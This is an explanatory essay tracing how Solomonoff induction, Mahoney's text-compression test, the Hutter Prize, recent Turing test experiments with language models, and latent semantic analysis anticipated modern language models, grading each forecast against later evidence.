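To work out M(x), a computer would have to find every program that prints x. Some programs run for a very long time before printing anything and others loop forever, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can tell them apart. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, and add up the weights of those that print x. The total approaches M(x) from below, but nobody can tell how much is still missing. AIXI has the same problem. Hutter designed a version with limits on time and program length, but its computing time grows exponentially with the length limit. The number of 1,000-bit programs is 2^1000, which has 302 digits.

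In a 2009 abstract, collected in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff wrote that the incomputability of his induction method "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". By contrast, Tom Sterkenburg concluded in 2018 that no computable approximation can have any of the ideal predictor's optimality properties, according to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026). Both could be right, since an approximation can predict well in practice without having those properties.

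Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, prove how much an approximation can weaken the guarantee. If a predictor's expected code length, averaged over all sources by their weights, is only η bits worse than the ideal, its extra error is also small on average, in proportion to η. But for a single source of complexity K, the extra error can be as large as η × 2^K, up to a constant factor. If η is a thousandth of a bit and K is 20, η × 2^K is about 1,000, while the ideal predictor's error is on the order of 20.

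Li and Teng's proof builds a predictor that is perfect except after one rare opening sequence, when it guesses at random for a long stretch. This flaw barely affects the average error because the sequence is so rare, but one source always begins with it, and the predictor makes many errors on that source. Li and Teng think this helps explain why language models do well on benchmarks and badly on unusual problems. The analogy is plausible, but the theorem is about predictors in general, and they did not measure how far a language model is from the ideal.

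### What the theory anticipated and what it left open

Solomonoff's theory describes a single predictor for every kind of data. It has no built-in grammar, dictionary or list of weekdays, and it treats French, chess moves and rainfall the same way. In this respect the theory was closer to the GPT models than Rosenfeld's plan to have experts supply the knowledge.

The theory also anticipated learning from context. Solomonoff's predictor is fixed and learns only by shifting weight among programs as the sequence gets longer, so a few examples of a new pattern are enough to change its predictions. This resembles in-context learning in GPT-3, and a theorem supports the comparison. If a network trained on sequences from many sources reaches the lowest possible average code length, it must predict like a weighted mixture of those sources and update the weights as the sequence continues. Real training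 only approximates this, and the starting weights reflect how common each source was in the training data rather than the length of its program.

But the theory does not describe how to build a predictor. It gives no reason to favour a transformer over an n-gram model, and it ignores how much computation prediction takes. Its guarantee also gives no useful estimate of how much text a learner needs. The ideal predictor's total loss in bits exceeds that of any other program by at most that program's length. If the other program is a model like Llama 2, this bound could be many times the size of the text to be predicted.

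The theory also gives no reason to train on human text in particular. Solomonoff's prior covers all computable sequences, most of which interest no one. A random program could in principle print the works of Shakespeare, but this is very unlikely. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) points out that people wrote the books, code and conversations that language models learn from, so this material suits the tasks people care about.

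### Text models on pictures, and networks trained on random programs

If language models have learned to predict in general, they should do well on data that is not text. Delétang and colleagues tested this by converting small greyscale image patches and short clips of speech into text characters. They then used Chinchilla, which had trained mainly on text, to compress them. Lower percentages are better:

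| Compressor | Images, % of original size | Speech, % of original size |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| PNG, made for images | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC, made for audio | 60.9 | 30.3 |
| Transformer with 3.2 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia | 215.8 | 228.2 |

These figures exclude the size of the models. (The abstract gives better results for Chinchilla, 43.4 and 16.4 per cent, than the paper's table.) The experimental result is striking. Some images or audio may have been in the training data in text form, but Delétang and colleagues think this unlikely. More probably, Chinchilla picked up regularities as it processed each sample, such as neighbouring pixels having similar brightness. That is learning from context, but it requires much less than a search over all programs.

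The small transformer more than doubled the size of the files, so predicting text is not enough to produce a general predictor. A larger model, more varied text or both must also be needed. The comparison cannot separate their effects because Chinchilla had both.

Grau-Moya and colleagues took a more direct approach. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained neural networks to predict the output. They also proved that a network's predictions converge to Solomonoff's as the limits on the programs are lifted, given unlimited data, a network able to represent the answer, and a training method able to find it. They call the assumptions about the network and its training unrealistic, and say that the conclusion follows "tautologically" once these are granted.

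The rest is experimental. Larger networks predicted better, and outputs of longer programs were harder to predict. Transformers trained on the random programs also did slightly better on separate tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings, but they failed on sequences longer than those in training. The most informative test used a simpler family of sources, for which the best possible predictor is known and computable. The largest transformer matched it almost exactly. So ordinary training can produce a network that predicts like an ideal weighted mixture, at least over a small family of sources. Grau-Moya and colleagues extend this to language models only by analogy, writing that one "could argue" that in-context learning is a sign of a rough approximation to Solomonoff induction. Hutter is an author of both papers, so neither is an independent test of his theory.

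### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, claim to have proved the stronger statement that training a language model approximates Solomonoff's prior and that next-token prediction approximates Solomonoff induction. They use arithmetic coding to combine a trained model and the compressed version of a text x into a program that prints x. Solomonoff's sum, M(x), includes every such program, so their combined weight cannot exceed M(x). Training shortens the compressed text, which raises the weight.

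The first part of this is sound, but the conclusion does not follow. A quantity can lie below M(x) and rise without getting close to it, because all the other programs that print x may contribute far more to M(x). Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim make this objection in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), and add that a later version by Wan and Mei openly assumes that the quantity gets close. Wan and Mei also build the model's weights into the computer, so gigabytes of learned numbers don't count towards the length of the program. Their construction uses nothing about the model except its code lengths, so it would work just as well with IBM's trigram model.

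Zenil and colleagues argue that training rewards a model only for matching its data, and that nothing in the loss weights programs by length. A network might still learn something like this weighting, but they consider good prediction "compatible with, but not diagnostic of" it. In one case they report, a method based on context counts predicted the next bit better than a transformer did but was no better at identifying the program that generated the data.

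Zenil and colleagues also tested 26 language models on streams of digits from simple programs. A mixture that gives a basic digit-counting predictor a weight of one tenth can never fall more than 3.32 bits (log₂ 10) behind that predictor. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind and the median model 36.5. This is decent evidence that the models are not that mixture. It is weaker evidence against mixtures in general, because the three best models levelled off at 7 to 13 bits behind, as they would if they gave the counting predictor a smaller weight. A model trained on prose may also just be bad at continuing strings of digits. In addition, Zenil and colleagues favour a rival method based on explicit search for programs.

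### How much credit the theory deserves

The success of neural networks gives little support to Solomonoff's theory, because his sum includes every computable predictor and would have been consistent with the success of any of them. If hand-written grammars had beaten neural networks, his supporters could have cited that as evidence too, since a grammar is a short program.

Solomonoff's theory should get credit for the parts that could have proved wrong about real machines. A general learner might have needed expert knowledge of each subject or new training for every task, but GPT-3 showed that one could do a great deal without either. However, Solomonoff's mathematics describes an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power, and it gave no reason to expect the same from a neural network trained on web pages.

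Solomonoff hoped his method would be used in real machines, and the 2009 abstract ends with its use in "a very strong AI system for very general problem solving". On direction, this hope is graded *partly borne out*. A general predictor of sequences did become the core of such systems, but their developers built it without Solomonoff's method, and whether training leads networks to something like it is still disputed. On data scale and modality, the grade for both Solomonoff and Hutter is *never claimed*, because their theory doesn't specify an amount of data or treat text differently from other data. Matthew Mahoney, citing Hutter's result, singled out human text as the thing to compress.

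## Text compression as a test of intelligence

Matthew Mahoney, a computer scientist at the Florida Institute of Technology, wanted to replace the Turing test with a text compression test, scored by the size of the compressed file. In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. A proper result takes many judges and depends on who they are, whereas compressing a standard text is quick and gives the same number whoever repeats it.

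Mahoney proposed this use of compression in a short 1999 abstract, *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*. He expanded on it in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, a web page that was online by 2006 and that he revised until 2009. He argued that ideal text compression is harder than passing the Turing test, so a machine that could compress text ideally could also pass the Turing test.

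### From compressed sizes to answers

The argument relies on the link between code length and probability. If an ideal compressor needs k bits for a string, the string has a probability of 2^(−k). Suppose the judge asks "What colour are roses?" and people only ever give three answers. With invented numbers, the compressor's output might look like this:

| String | Compressed size | Probability of the string | Probability of the answer |
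|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 17 bits | 1/131,072 | |
| The question, then "Red" | 18 bits | 1/262,144 | 1/2 |
| The question, then "Pink" | 19 bits | 1/524,288 | 1/4 |
| The question, then "White" | 19 bits | 1/524,288 | 1/4 |

The chance that a person answers question q with answer a is P(qa)/P(q), the probability of the question and answer together divided by the probability of the question alone. For "Red", this is 1/262,144 divided by 1/131,072, or 1/2. A machine with these probabilities could choose its answers at random in the same proportions as people do, and the judge could not tell its answers from a person's. The string q can also contain the whole conversation so far, so the machine can answer follow-up questions and stay consistent with its earlier answers.

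Mahoney assumed that the judge and the human contestant share one probability distribution, so they would answer any question in the same way, and that the judge can tell when an answer departs from it. He argued that dropping either assumption helps the machine. If people differ, the judge will attribute the machine's odd answers to individual variation. If the judge is worse at recognising unlikely answers than at avoiding them, the judge will miss more of the machine's unlikely answers.

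The argument depends mostly on a third assumption, that the machine knows the probability of every string. Mahoney did not say how far a machine could fall short of this and still pass the Turing test. The strings must also include conversations. Mahoney chose encyclopaedia articles for his benchmark, and a machine that predicted those perfectly might still reply in conversation in the style of an encyclopaedia article.

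The 1999 abstract partly deals with imperfect machines. Mahoney supposed that the judge picks the contestant whose answers are less surprising, as measured by their code length under the judge's own expectations. In the example, "Red" has a code length of 1 bit and the other two answers have 2 bits each, so a person's answers average 1.5 bits. A machine that always says "Red" averages 1 bit and beats the person, even though its distribution is wrong. The same machine would fail as a compressor because it gives "Pink" a probability of zero and has no code for it. Mahoney therefore considered compression the harder problem.

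Mahoney defended compression as a test of intelligence even though people, who would pass the Turing test, can't compress text efficiently. He argued that people are good at the difficult part, which is knowing that "roses are red" is more likely than "roses are rod". They fail at compression because the sender and receiver of a compressed file must agree exactly on every probability. No two people do, and even one person's estimates change from day to day. A computer meets this requirement easily because it can repeat its own calculation exactly.

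### Mahoney's evidence and his hedges

In 1999, Mahoney tested seven compression programs on *Alice in Wonderland* and Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd*. The best needed 1.86 bits per character for *Alice*, compared with an estimated 1.3 or less for people in the guessing and betting experiments. He then swapped pairs of letters, words or phrases in the books. The swaps would not affect a program that relies only on how common each letter is, but they would hurt one that relies on word order. The better compressors generally lost more, and Mahoney concluded that they made greater use of grammar and meaning. The result is suggestive, but swapping two phrases also creates unusual word sequences where the pieces join, which could hurt even a program that makes no use of meaning.

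He expected progress to come from programs that learned a language model from text rather than from knowledge coded by hand. He pointed out that people had been trying to code knowledge by hand for 50 years, including 22 years on Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge in a form computers could use. His forecast of the mechanism is *borne out*, and it is better than Rosenfeld's hope that experts would supply the missing knowledge.

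One heading on Mahoney's page reads "Text Compression is Equivalent to AI", but when asked whether the benchmark would lead to AI, he wrote "That is not known." He believed that a program that compressed the text as well as a person could predict it would solve the problem of building a language model, but that making the model useful would still require someone to collect the knowledge each application needed. He also left open whether a machine could learn a language model from text alone, although he suspected that any knowledge that can be tested in words can also be learned from words.

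Mahoney's hedge about usefulness is *partly borne out*. Good prediction alone did not make a useful system, so developers added post-training. But GPT-3 could attempt many tasks without anyone collecting knowledge for each one. Mahoney was right about the direction but somewhat too cautious about how much a single model could do.

### Why the Hutter Prize counts the decompressor

In 2006 Marcus Hutter began funding the Hutter Prize for compressing an excerpt of Wikipedia, which is now one gigabyte long. According to the contest's website, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, the aim is to encourage intelligent programs "as a path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The score is the size of the compressed file plus the size of the program that decompresses it.

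The decompressor's size counts towards the score, so an entrant gains nothing by putting a copy of Wikipedia inside it and submitting an empty file. The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, a page of questions and answers, presents this as a trade-off between the size of the model and the size of the compressed data. A model that stores the whole text needs no bits for the data but is as large as the text, while a tiny model that contains no information about the text saves no bits. The best entry is somewhere in between, and it must use regularities in the text that take less space to describe than they save.

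Counting the decompressor's size in the total is a good defence against memorisation, which has made other scores hard to interpret, such as LLaMA's on Wikipedia. The rule also added almost nothing to entrants' totals at first. In 2006, Mahoney reported that the decompressor made up only about 0.01 per cent of the total for most programs on his own benchmark, which had the same rule.

Large neural networks are too big to compete, since even Llama 2's weights take up far more space than the contest's one gigabyte of text. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* calculates how much text would justify a larger model. Suppose a model is one terabyte larger than its rival and saves an extra 0.01 bits on every byte of text. The additional terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the larger model would have to compress 800 terabytes of text to offset its size.

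An entrant can get round this by submitting the short program for an untrained network and leaving out the learned weights. The network predicts the first piece of text, trains on it, predicts the next piece, and so on. The decompressor starts from the same untrained network and repeats the same training on the text it has recovered, so it arrives at the same weights at every step. According to the Hutter Prize page, large transformers have achieved record code lengths in this way but are too slow for the contest, which allows about 50 hours and less than 10 gigabytes of memory on roughly one processor core. Mahoney's *Rules for the Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2006) sets no such limits, and a transformer by Fabrice Bellard rose to the top of that benchmark.

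Even with unlimited time, a network trained like this could learn only from the contest's gigabyte. GPT-3 trained on hundreds of times as much text and could apply what it had learned to each new text. The prize therefore measures how much a program can learn from a fixed, fairly small amount of text rather than how well a machine can predict. Mahoney chose a gigabyte partly because he thought a person takes in about that much language in a lifetime. The organisers allow no outside database because they believe Wikipedia contains enough knowledge, and they say the contest should use larger sources if it doesn't.

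The Hutter Prize is *not borne out* as a practical route to general intelligence. According to *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, it has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in 20 years, apart from providing files that other researchers use as test data. The builders of the GPT models improved prediction by making models bigger and giving them more text, but the contest penalises bigger models and forbids extra text. This counts against the contest's design more than the idea behind it, because the GPT models still succeeded by predicting text better.

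### People lose to a small model

Mahoney would consider language modelling solved when a model matched human performance in Shannon's guessing game. He assumed that people are very good at this game, and reasoned that they must implicitly know the probability of every string because their own speech and writing follow that distribution "by definition". But fluent writers are not necessarily good at predicting other people's words.

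In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had 60 people play a version of the game with tokens instead of letters. Each player guessed the most likely next token in a random passage from a public collection of web pages, saw the right answer and guessed again. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29 per cent of the time. GPT-3 was right 56 per cent of the time on the same material. Even GPT-Neo-125M, a language model with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, did better than every player. Practice didn't seem to help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and their accuracy stayed between 26 and 32 per cent.

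The comparison is a little unfair to people because a token can be a fragment of a word, and the players had not studied how GPT-2's vocabulary divides words. Shlegeris and colleagues excluded the 6.3 per cent of cases where the right answer was a line break or another symbol that players could not enter. They also looked separately at tokens that were whole words, about 62 per cent of the total, and found a considerably smaller gap between people and models. They could not tell whether the gap shrank because the filter removed awkward tokens or because it also removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do.

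A second experiment tried to estimate human perplexity. In it, 54 people saw a passage and two possible next tokens, one real and one generated by a small version of GPT-2, and gave the probability that a particular one was real. People again did worse than the small GPT-2. This result is less reliable, since it rests on only 120 passages and some participants found the scoring confusing. People who are bad at stating probabilities would also score poorly even if they knew which word came next.

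GPT-Neo-125M predicted text better than people did, but it was clearly not a general intelligence. The experiment doesn't show that prediction has little to do with intelligence, because GPT-3 was both a much better predictor than GPT-Neo-125M and a much more capable model. A more plausible conclusion is that human performance at prediction was the wrong threshold for general intelligence. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that writing coherently requires only one reasonable continuation, while predicting well requires weighing all the plausible ones. Predicting web pages also requires a huge range of knowledge, perhaps more than anyone could remember. A model can therefore outpredict people by knowing more football results and brand names, long before it reasons as well as they do.

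The view that human-level compression shows human-level intelligence is therefore *not borne out*. Mahoney's 1999 argument survives because it is about an ideal compressor, and a machine can predict much better than people and still be far from ideal. He is also partly protected because he claimed in print only that a program with human-level compression would have solved language modelling. The Hutter Prize's question page makes a stronger claim, suggesting that most people would agree that a program that exceeded human performance in this way was generally intelligent. However, that page has been edited since 2017, so it may not count as an early forecast.

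### How an average can hide reasoning

Compression scores average over every token, and most tokens don't require much thought. To show why compression needs understanding, the Hutter Prize page gives a Wikipedia passage about characters in web documents with 12 words removed. A reader can fill in "HTML" before "documents" by matching patterns elsewhere in the passage. "Represented" requires some grammar, "two" requires counting the types that the passage goes on to list, and some of the technical terms require knowledge of the subject. The example shows that better understanding allows better prediction. But a predictor gets credit for every word it guesses, whatever the reason, so its score can improve a great deal on the easy words even if it still can't do the counting that "two" requires.

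A model can compress the text of an exam better than another model and still do much worse on the exam. Suppose an exam has 100 multiple-choice questions, each 400 characters long and followed by the letter of the correct answer. A model that needs 1 bit per character uses 40,000 bits for the questions. If it assigns equal probability to four options, each answer takes another 2 bits, for a total of 40,200. A second model that predicts the questions equally well and every answer with certainty needs only 40,000 bits, about 0.5 per cent fewer. A third model that does no better than chance on the answers, but encodes the questions in 1 per cent fewer bits, needs 39,600 bits for the questions and 200 for the answers. Its total is 39,800 bits, 200 fewer than the model that gets full marks.

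An advocate of compression could reply that a model can't improve its score indefinitely by learning style, spelling and common phrases. Wording has some irreducible uncertainty, so once the model has learned everything useful about it, any further savings must come from predicting the answers. That seems right, and it is why the argument works for an ideal compressor. It also means that the abilities people care about most may appear late and barely improve the score. Anyone using bits per character as a test of intelligence needs to know which parts of the text a model has learned to predict better, as well as how many bits it has saved.

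### Machines that pass the Turing test

Mahoney's argument ends with a machine that passes the Turing test, and machines have now done so in several experiments. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), first circulated in 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from a paid research website, and analysed 1,023 games. In each game, a judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person. If judges could not distinguish the machine from a person, they would choose the machine half the time.

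| Machine | Instructions | Judged to be the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Play a particular character | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | Play a particular character | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | Convince the judge you are human | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Convince the judge you are human | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | None | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Convince the judge you are human | 21% |

The character was an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. ELIZA was included to check that the judges were paying attention, and its low score shows they were not just guessing. A later replication extended the games to 15 minutes and used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Judges took GPT-5 for the human in 59 per cent of games, LLaMA in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. This is good evidence that judges can no longer tell people from suitably instructed models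 in short conversations.

It is weaker evidence that prediction alone was enough, because all the modern systems had been through post-training and did much worse without detailed instructions. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggested that the models could appear human but might be less able to work out how to do so.

A newer experiment casts some doubt on this. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) asked the model itself to write the instructions. They ran the test in Finnish, with ChatGPT 5.2 and games lasting 30 to 100 minutes, and had expected the judges to identify the model. In the final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. With only 36 games, the study could have been too small to detect a real advantage for the judges. The researchers also matched the length of the model's answers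 to the human's, which removed one possible clue.

GPT-4.5's 73 per cent bears out Mahoney's 1999 claim that a machine could be judged human more often than real people are, without matching the human distribution. In his account, a machine wins when its answers fit the judge's expectations better than a real person's do, and those expectations may be wrong. The Finnish judges often treated colloquial language as a sign of a human author. In the 23 exchanges where they explicitly gave this reason, they were right only twice, wrong 15 times and undecided in the rest. Jones and Bergen explain their own result in much the same way, but add that judges also have expectations about machines. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude to be an AI.

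His claim that differences between people always help the machine is less well supported. LLaMA, playing its character, fooled the paid participants 65 per cent of the time but the students only 45 per cent. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students could draw on shared knowledge, such as the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus. If so, a judge and a human contestant from the same group have an advantage over a machine that has learned how people talk in general.

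Mahoney's use of the Turing test as the definition of intelligence is also a problem. Turing imagined judges asking about chess, arithmetic and poetry, but 61 per cent of the five-minute games involved small talk and only 12 per cent tested knowledge or reasoning. Judges who cited a contestant's lack of knowledge as a reason for thinking it human were among the most accurate. GPT-4o, which can write working computer programs, did no better than ELIZA, which follows a short list of rules for turning a person's statements into questions.

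## Learning word meaning from text: distributional semantics and latent semantic analysis

Mahoney suspected that a machine could learn from words any knowledge that people can test in words. Linguists and psychologists had already made a narrower claim, known as distributional semantics, that a learner can get a word's meaning from the contexts in which it occurs. By 1997 this idea had led to a program that did as well on an English vocabulary test as the average foreign applicant to American colleges.

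### Harris and Firth

Zellig Harris (1954), an American linguist, argued that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution". A word's distribution is the set of contexts in which people use it. Suppose a researcher removes "oculist" from many sentences and asks people to fill the gaps. People would offer "eye-doctor" nearly everywhere, except in sentences like "An oculist is just an eye-doctor under a fancier name". They would seldom offer "lawyer" in a sentence about having one's eyes examined. Harris had people in mind, but filling gaps is close to what a language model does.

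Harris's claim was modest. He denied that the structure of language matches meaning one to one, and pointed out that people can have ideas they cannot readily express. Y. Bar-Hillel, the colleague who suggested the oculist example to him, doubted that anyone could establish such correlations. Harris's claim about meaning is graded *borne out*, since language models learn which words are similar from their use alone. His grade on whether this would lead to general intelligence is *never claimed*.

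The British linguist J. R. Firth wrote the better-known line, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps", which Language Log's *Back to Bacon* calls the implicit slogan of language-model research. The line comes from a discussion of the word "ass" in *A Synopsis of Linguistic Theory, 1930-1955* (1957). Firth observed that "ass" habitually appears in phrases such as "you silly ass", and counted this company as one of the word's meanings. He warned against taking it for the whole meaning, because a full account also needed the situation, including who was speaking, what objects were present and what effect the words had. Firth therefore deserves less credit than his slogan suggests, and is arguably closer to those who think text is not enough.

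### The puzzle of the seventh grader

In 1997 Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at the University of Colorado, and Susan Dumais, of the telephone research company Bellcore, made a much stronger claim in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*. They began with a puzzle. A typical American seventh grader learns 10 to 15 new words a day, mostly from reading. But she reads only about 50 paragraphs a day, and in experiments children learned about one word for every 20 paragraphs. At that rate she would learn only two or three words a day, so she seems to learn most of her new words without having read them that day.

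Plato thought that people know so much from so little evidence because they are born with most of their knowledge. Landauer and Dumais proposed instead that learners can combine the vast number of weak relations between words. A paragraph about dogs and fur can then improve a child's grasp of "rabbit", even if it never mentions rabbits. They tested the idea with latent semantic analysis (LSA), a method first developed for searching documents.

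### How latent semantic analysis works

LSA begins with a table that has a row for every word and a column for every passage. Each cell contains the number of times that word appears in that passage, so the table does not include word order.

In the second step, LSA replaces each count with the logarithm of one plus the count, so three occurrences in a passage weigh twice as much as one. It then divides the result by the word's entropy, which measures how evenly the word is spread over the passages. A word spread evenly over two passages has an entropy of 1 bit, and one spread evenly over 1,024 passages has an entropy of 10 bits. An occurrence of the second word therefore counts a tenth as much, which is sensible because it gives so little information about the topic.

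The third step, singular value decomposition, breaks the table into separate patterns and ranks them by how much of the table they account for. LSA keeps only the strongest few hundred. Each word becomes a vector, a list of numbers giving its share of each remaining pattern. Finally, LSA compares two words by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

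An invented example, without the weighting, shows what the third step achieves. Four passages contain two content words each: "patient" and "doctor" in the first, "patient" and "physician" in the second, "tune" and "violin" in the third, and "tune" and "fiddle" in the fourth.

| Word | Counts in passages 1 to 4 | After keeping two patterns |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| physician | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 |
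| patient | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| violin | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| fiddle | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| tune | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

"Doctor" and "physician" never share a passage, so the cosine between their original rows is 0. The decomposition finds two strong patterns in the table, (1, 1, 0, 0) for the medical passages and (0, 0, 1, 1) for the musical ones. It also finds two weaker patterns, (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), for the differences within each pair. The row for "doctor" is half of (1, 1, 0, 0) plus half of (1, −1, 0, 0). The row for "physician" is half of the first pattern minus half of the second. Once LSA discards the weak patterns, the two rows are identical and their cosine is 1. In effect, LSA treats the choice between the two words as chance variation. The cosine between "doctor" and "violin" is still 0.

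Landauer and Dumais give a less tidy example based on the titles of nine technical memoranda, five about how people use computers and four about a branch of mathematics. "Human" and "user" never appear in the same title, and the correlation between their rows in the table is −0.38. After LSA reduces the table to two patterns, the correlation rises to 0.94.

### The synonym test

For the main experiment, Landauer and Dumais used 4.6 million words from an encyclopaedia for young students. They took up to 2,000 characters from each of 30,473 articles, which gave a table with 60,768 rows, and kept about 300 patterns. They then tested LSA on 80 questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language. The task in each question is to pick which of four words is closest in meaning to a given word, and LSA's answer was the one with the highest cosine.

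LSA scored 64.4 per cent on the 80-question test. Applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5 per cent, which Landauer and Dumais had heard was good enough for admission to many universities. The two scores are so close partly by luck, because a test of that length has a margin of error of several points. The result was still remarkable for a program that had no dictionary or grammar and ignored word order.

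LSA's score depended heavily on the number of patterns. After a correction for guessing, it was about 53 per cent with 300 patterns, 16 per cent with the full table and 13 per cent with only two or three. The full table gives LSA no basis for connecting "doctor" with "physician", and using two or three patterns groups too many unrelated words together. Landauer and Dumais tried many settings on the same 80 questions, so the best score slightly overstates LSA's performance. However, a fairly wide range of settings around 300 scored between 45 and 53 per cent.

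They also estimated how much LSA learned about words from passages that did not contain them. They replaced some of the test words with nonsense words in a chosen number of passages to control how often LSA encountered each word. They separately varied the number of passages that contained none of the test words. More passages of either kind improved LSA's answers. They fitted a formula to these results and applied it to a simulated seventh grader who had already read 3.8 million words. Each new paragraph added about 0.05 words to the student's vocabulary through the words it contained, and 0.15 words through its effect on all the others. At 50 paragraphs a day, the student would learn 10 new words, three quarters of them indirectly.

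This agrees well with the lower estimates for real children, but it doesn't show that children learn in the same way. The simulated child "knows" a word to the extent that she would probably get it right on a multiple-choice test, and the figure of 10 depends on the fitted formula. Landauer and Dumais offered two conclusions. The experiment better supports the more cautious one, that ordinary text contains much of the information needed to answer vocabulary questions, than the radical one, that a mechanism like LSA's might underlie all human learning of knowledge.

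The cautious claim is *borne out*, because GPT-3 learned far more about words from text than which ones are similar. The radical claim was about human minds, so the success of language models is only indirect evidence for it. The grade for how much text a generally capable machine would need is *never claimed*. But Landauer and Dumais said that if LSA had needed much more text than a person, its method would have to be missing something important. GPT-3 needed much more text than a person, so by that standard it is missing something too, though it also learned much more than vocabulary.

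### Newspapers, matchbooks and the wind

In *Symbol Grounding and Meaning* (2000), Glenberg and Robertson argued that LSA could not be a theory of meaning because it relates words only to other words. They imagined a traveller who lands in a foreign country with only a dictionary written in the local language. When she looks up the words on a sign, every definition leads to more words she doesn't understand. In their view, LSA lacks grounding, a connection between words and perception or action.

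Landauer and Dumais had anticipated this objection. They agreed that words must occasionally be connected to real things, but thought that most of what people know about the things words refer to "may well be inferred from experience with words alone". If a learner already knows from text that a rabbit is a furry animal with ears, seeing a few rabbits should be enough to connect the word to the animal. They suggested adding pictures to LSA's table as extra columns. Glenberg and Robertson replied that someone would first have to tell the program which pictures contained rabbits. They also cited evidence that children can't learn a language just by watching television, even though it provides both words and pictures.

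Glenberg and Robertson's experiments used descriptions of unusual actions. People easily saw that a newspaper could protect someone's face from the wind and that a matchbook could not. Glenberg and Robertson argued that readers picture the object, work out what a body could do with it, and check whether this fits the goal. They concluded that ungrounded symbols "cannot, in principle" capture the meaning of new situations. Curt Burgess, who had helped create HAL, a model similar to latent semantic analysis that they had also criticized, disputed this conclusion in *Theory and operational definitions in computational memory models* (2000).

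The experiments are good evidence against LSA as an account of how people understand sentences, but weaker evidence that understanding requires a body. LSA represents a sentence by averaging the vectors of its words, so replacing "newspaper" with "matchbook" barely changes the result, and "the dog bit the man" gets the same vector as "the man bit the dog". Any method that averages word vectors would struggle, whether or not its words were grounded.

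GPT-3 allows a better test because it takes account of word order and was trained only on text. Jones, Bergen and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer language models in 2022. Only GPT-3 was sensitive to the difference between possible and impossible actions, and it was less sensitive than people were. The objection is therefore *partly borne out*, because it was right about LSA and about a remaining gap, but the claim that no ungrounded system could make this distinction was too sweeping.

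### French's questions and Turney's search engine

Turney (2007), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, distinguishes the view that ungrounded words are meaningless to a machine from the stronger view that only a computer with a body could pass the Turing test. Someone who holds only the first view can still expect the machine to give good answers. The cognitive scientist Robert French defended the stronger view in 1990. He thought a judge could expose any machine without human experience by asking about subtle associations, such as whether "Flugblogs" would be a good name for a breakfast cereal. People have never considered the question, but their answers draw on a lifetime of sounds, foods and advertisements. The judge could survey people beforehand and check whether the machine's answers matched theirs.

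Peter Turney, a Canadian computer scientist, replied in 2001 that a machine could find many of these associations in text. He used a search engine to count how often words appeared near each other on the web, and compared this with the number expected by chance. Suppose, for example, that out of a million pages, 1,000 mention purses and 10,000 mention weapons. If the two were unrelated, about ten pages would mention both. If 40 do, the association is four times as strong as chance, which suggests that a purse is a more plausible weapon than its definition implies. Turney's method scored 74 per cent on the 80 synonym questions used to test LSA. It was cruder than LSA, because it didn't use singular value decomposition, but it made up for this by drawing on vastly more text.

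French and Christophe Labiouse responded in 2002 with four problems for programs that count co-occurrences:

- Similarity depends on the question being asked, while these programs give each pair of words a fixed score.
- The programs miss abstract patterns, such as the ones people use in analogies.
- They lack knowledge that people get from living in the world.
- They treat words as indivisible, so they can't use the sound or spelling of an invented name.

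These were fair criticisms of Turney's program, but only the third is about the limits of text. The others are about the method, and transformers largely avoid them. For example, GPT-2 splits an unfamiliar word like "Flugblogs" into familiar pieces, which give it some information about the word even if the word never appeared in its training data.

French's prediction about the Turing test is *not borne out* for the test as researchers have run it, since Jones and Bergen's judges often took LLaMA, a text-only model, for the human. Those judges made small talk for a few minutes, but French had imagined one who would ask carefully chosen questions and compare the answers with survey results. A text-only model might do worse against such a judge.

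### What survived of the mechanism

LSA's way of representing words is still in use. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes large language models as a generalisation of distributional semantics and compares the vectors in their first layer to the older word vectors. GPT-2 starts with a list of 1,600 numbers for each token, much as LSA had about 300 for each word, and both sets of numbers come from text.

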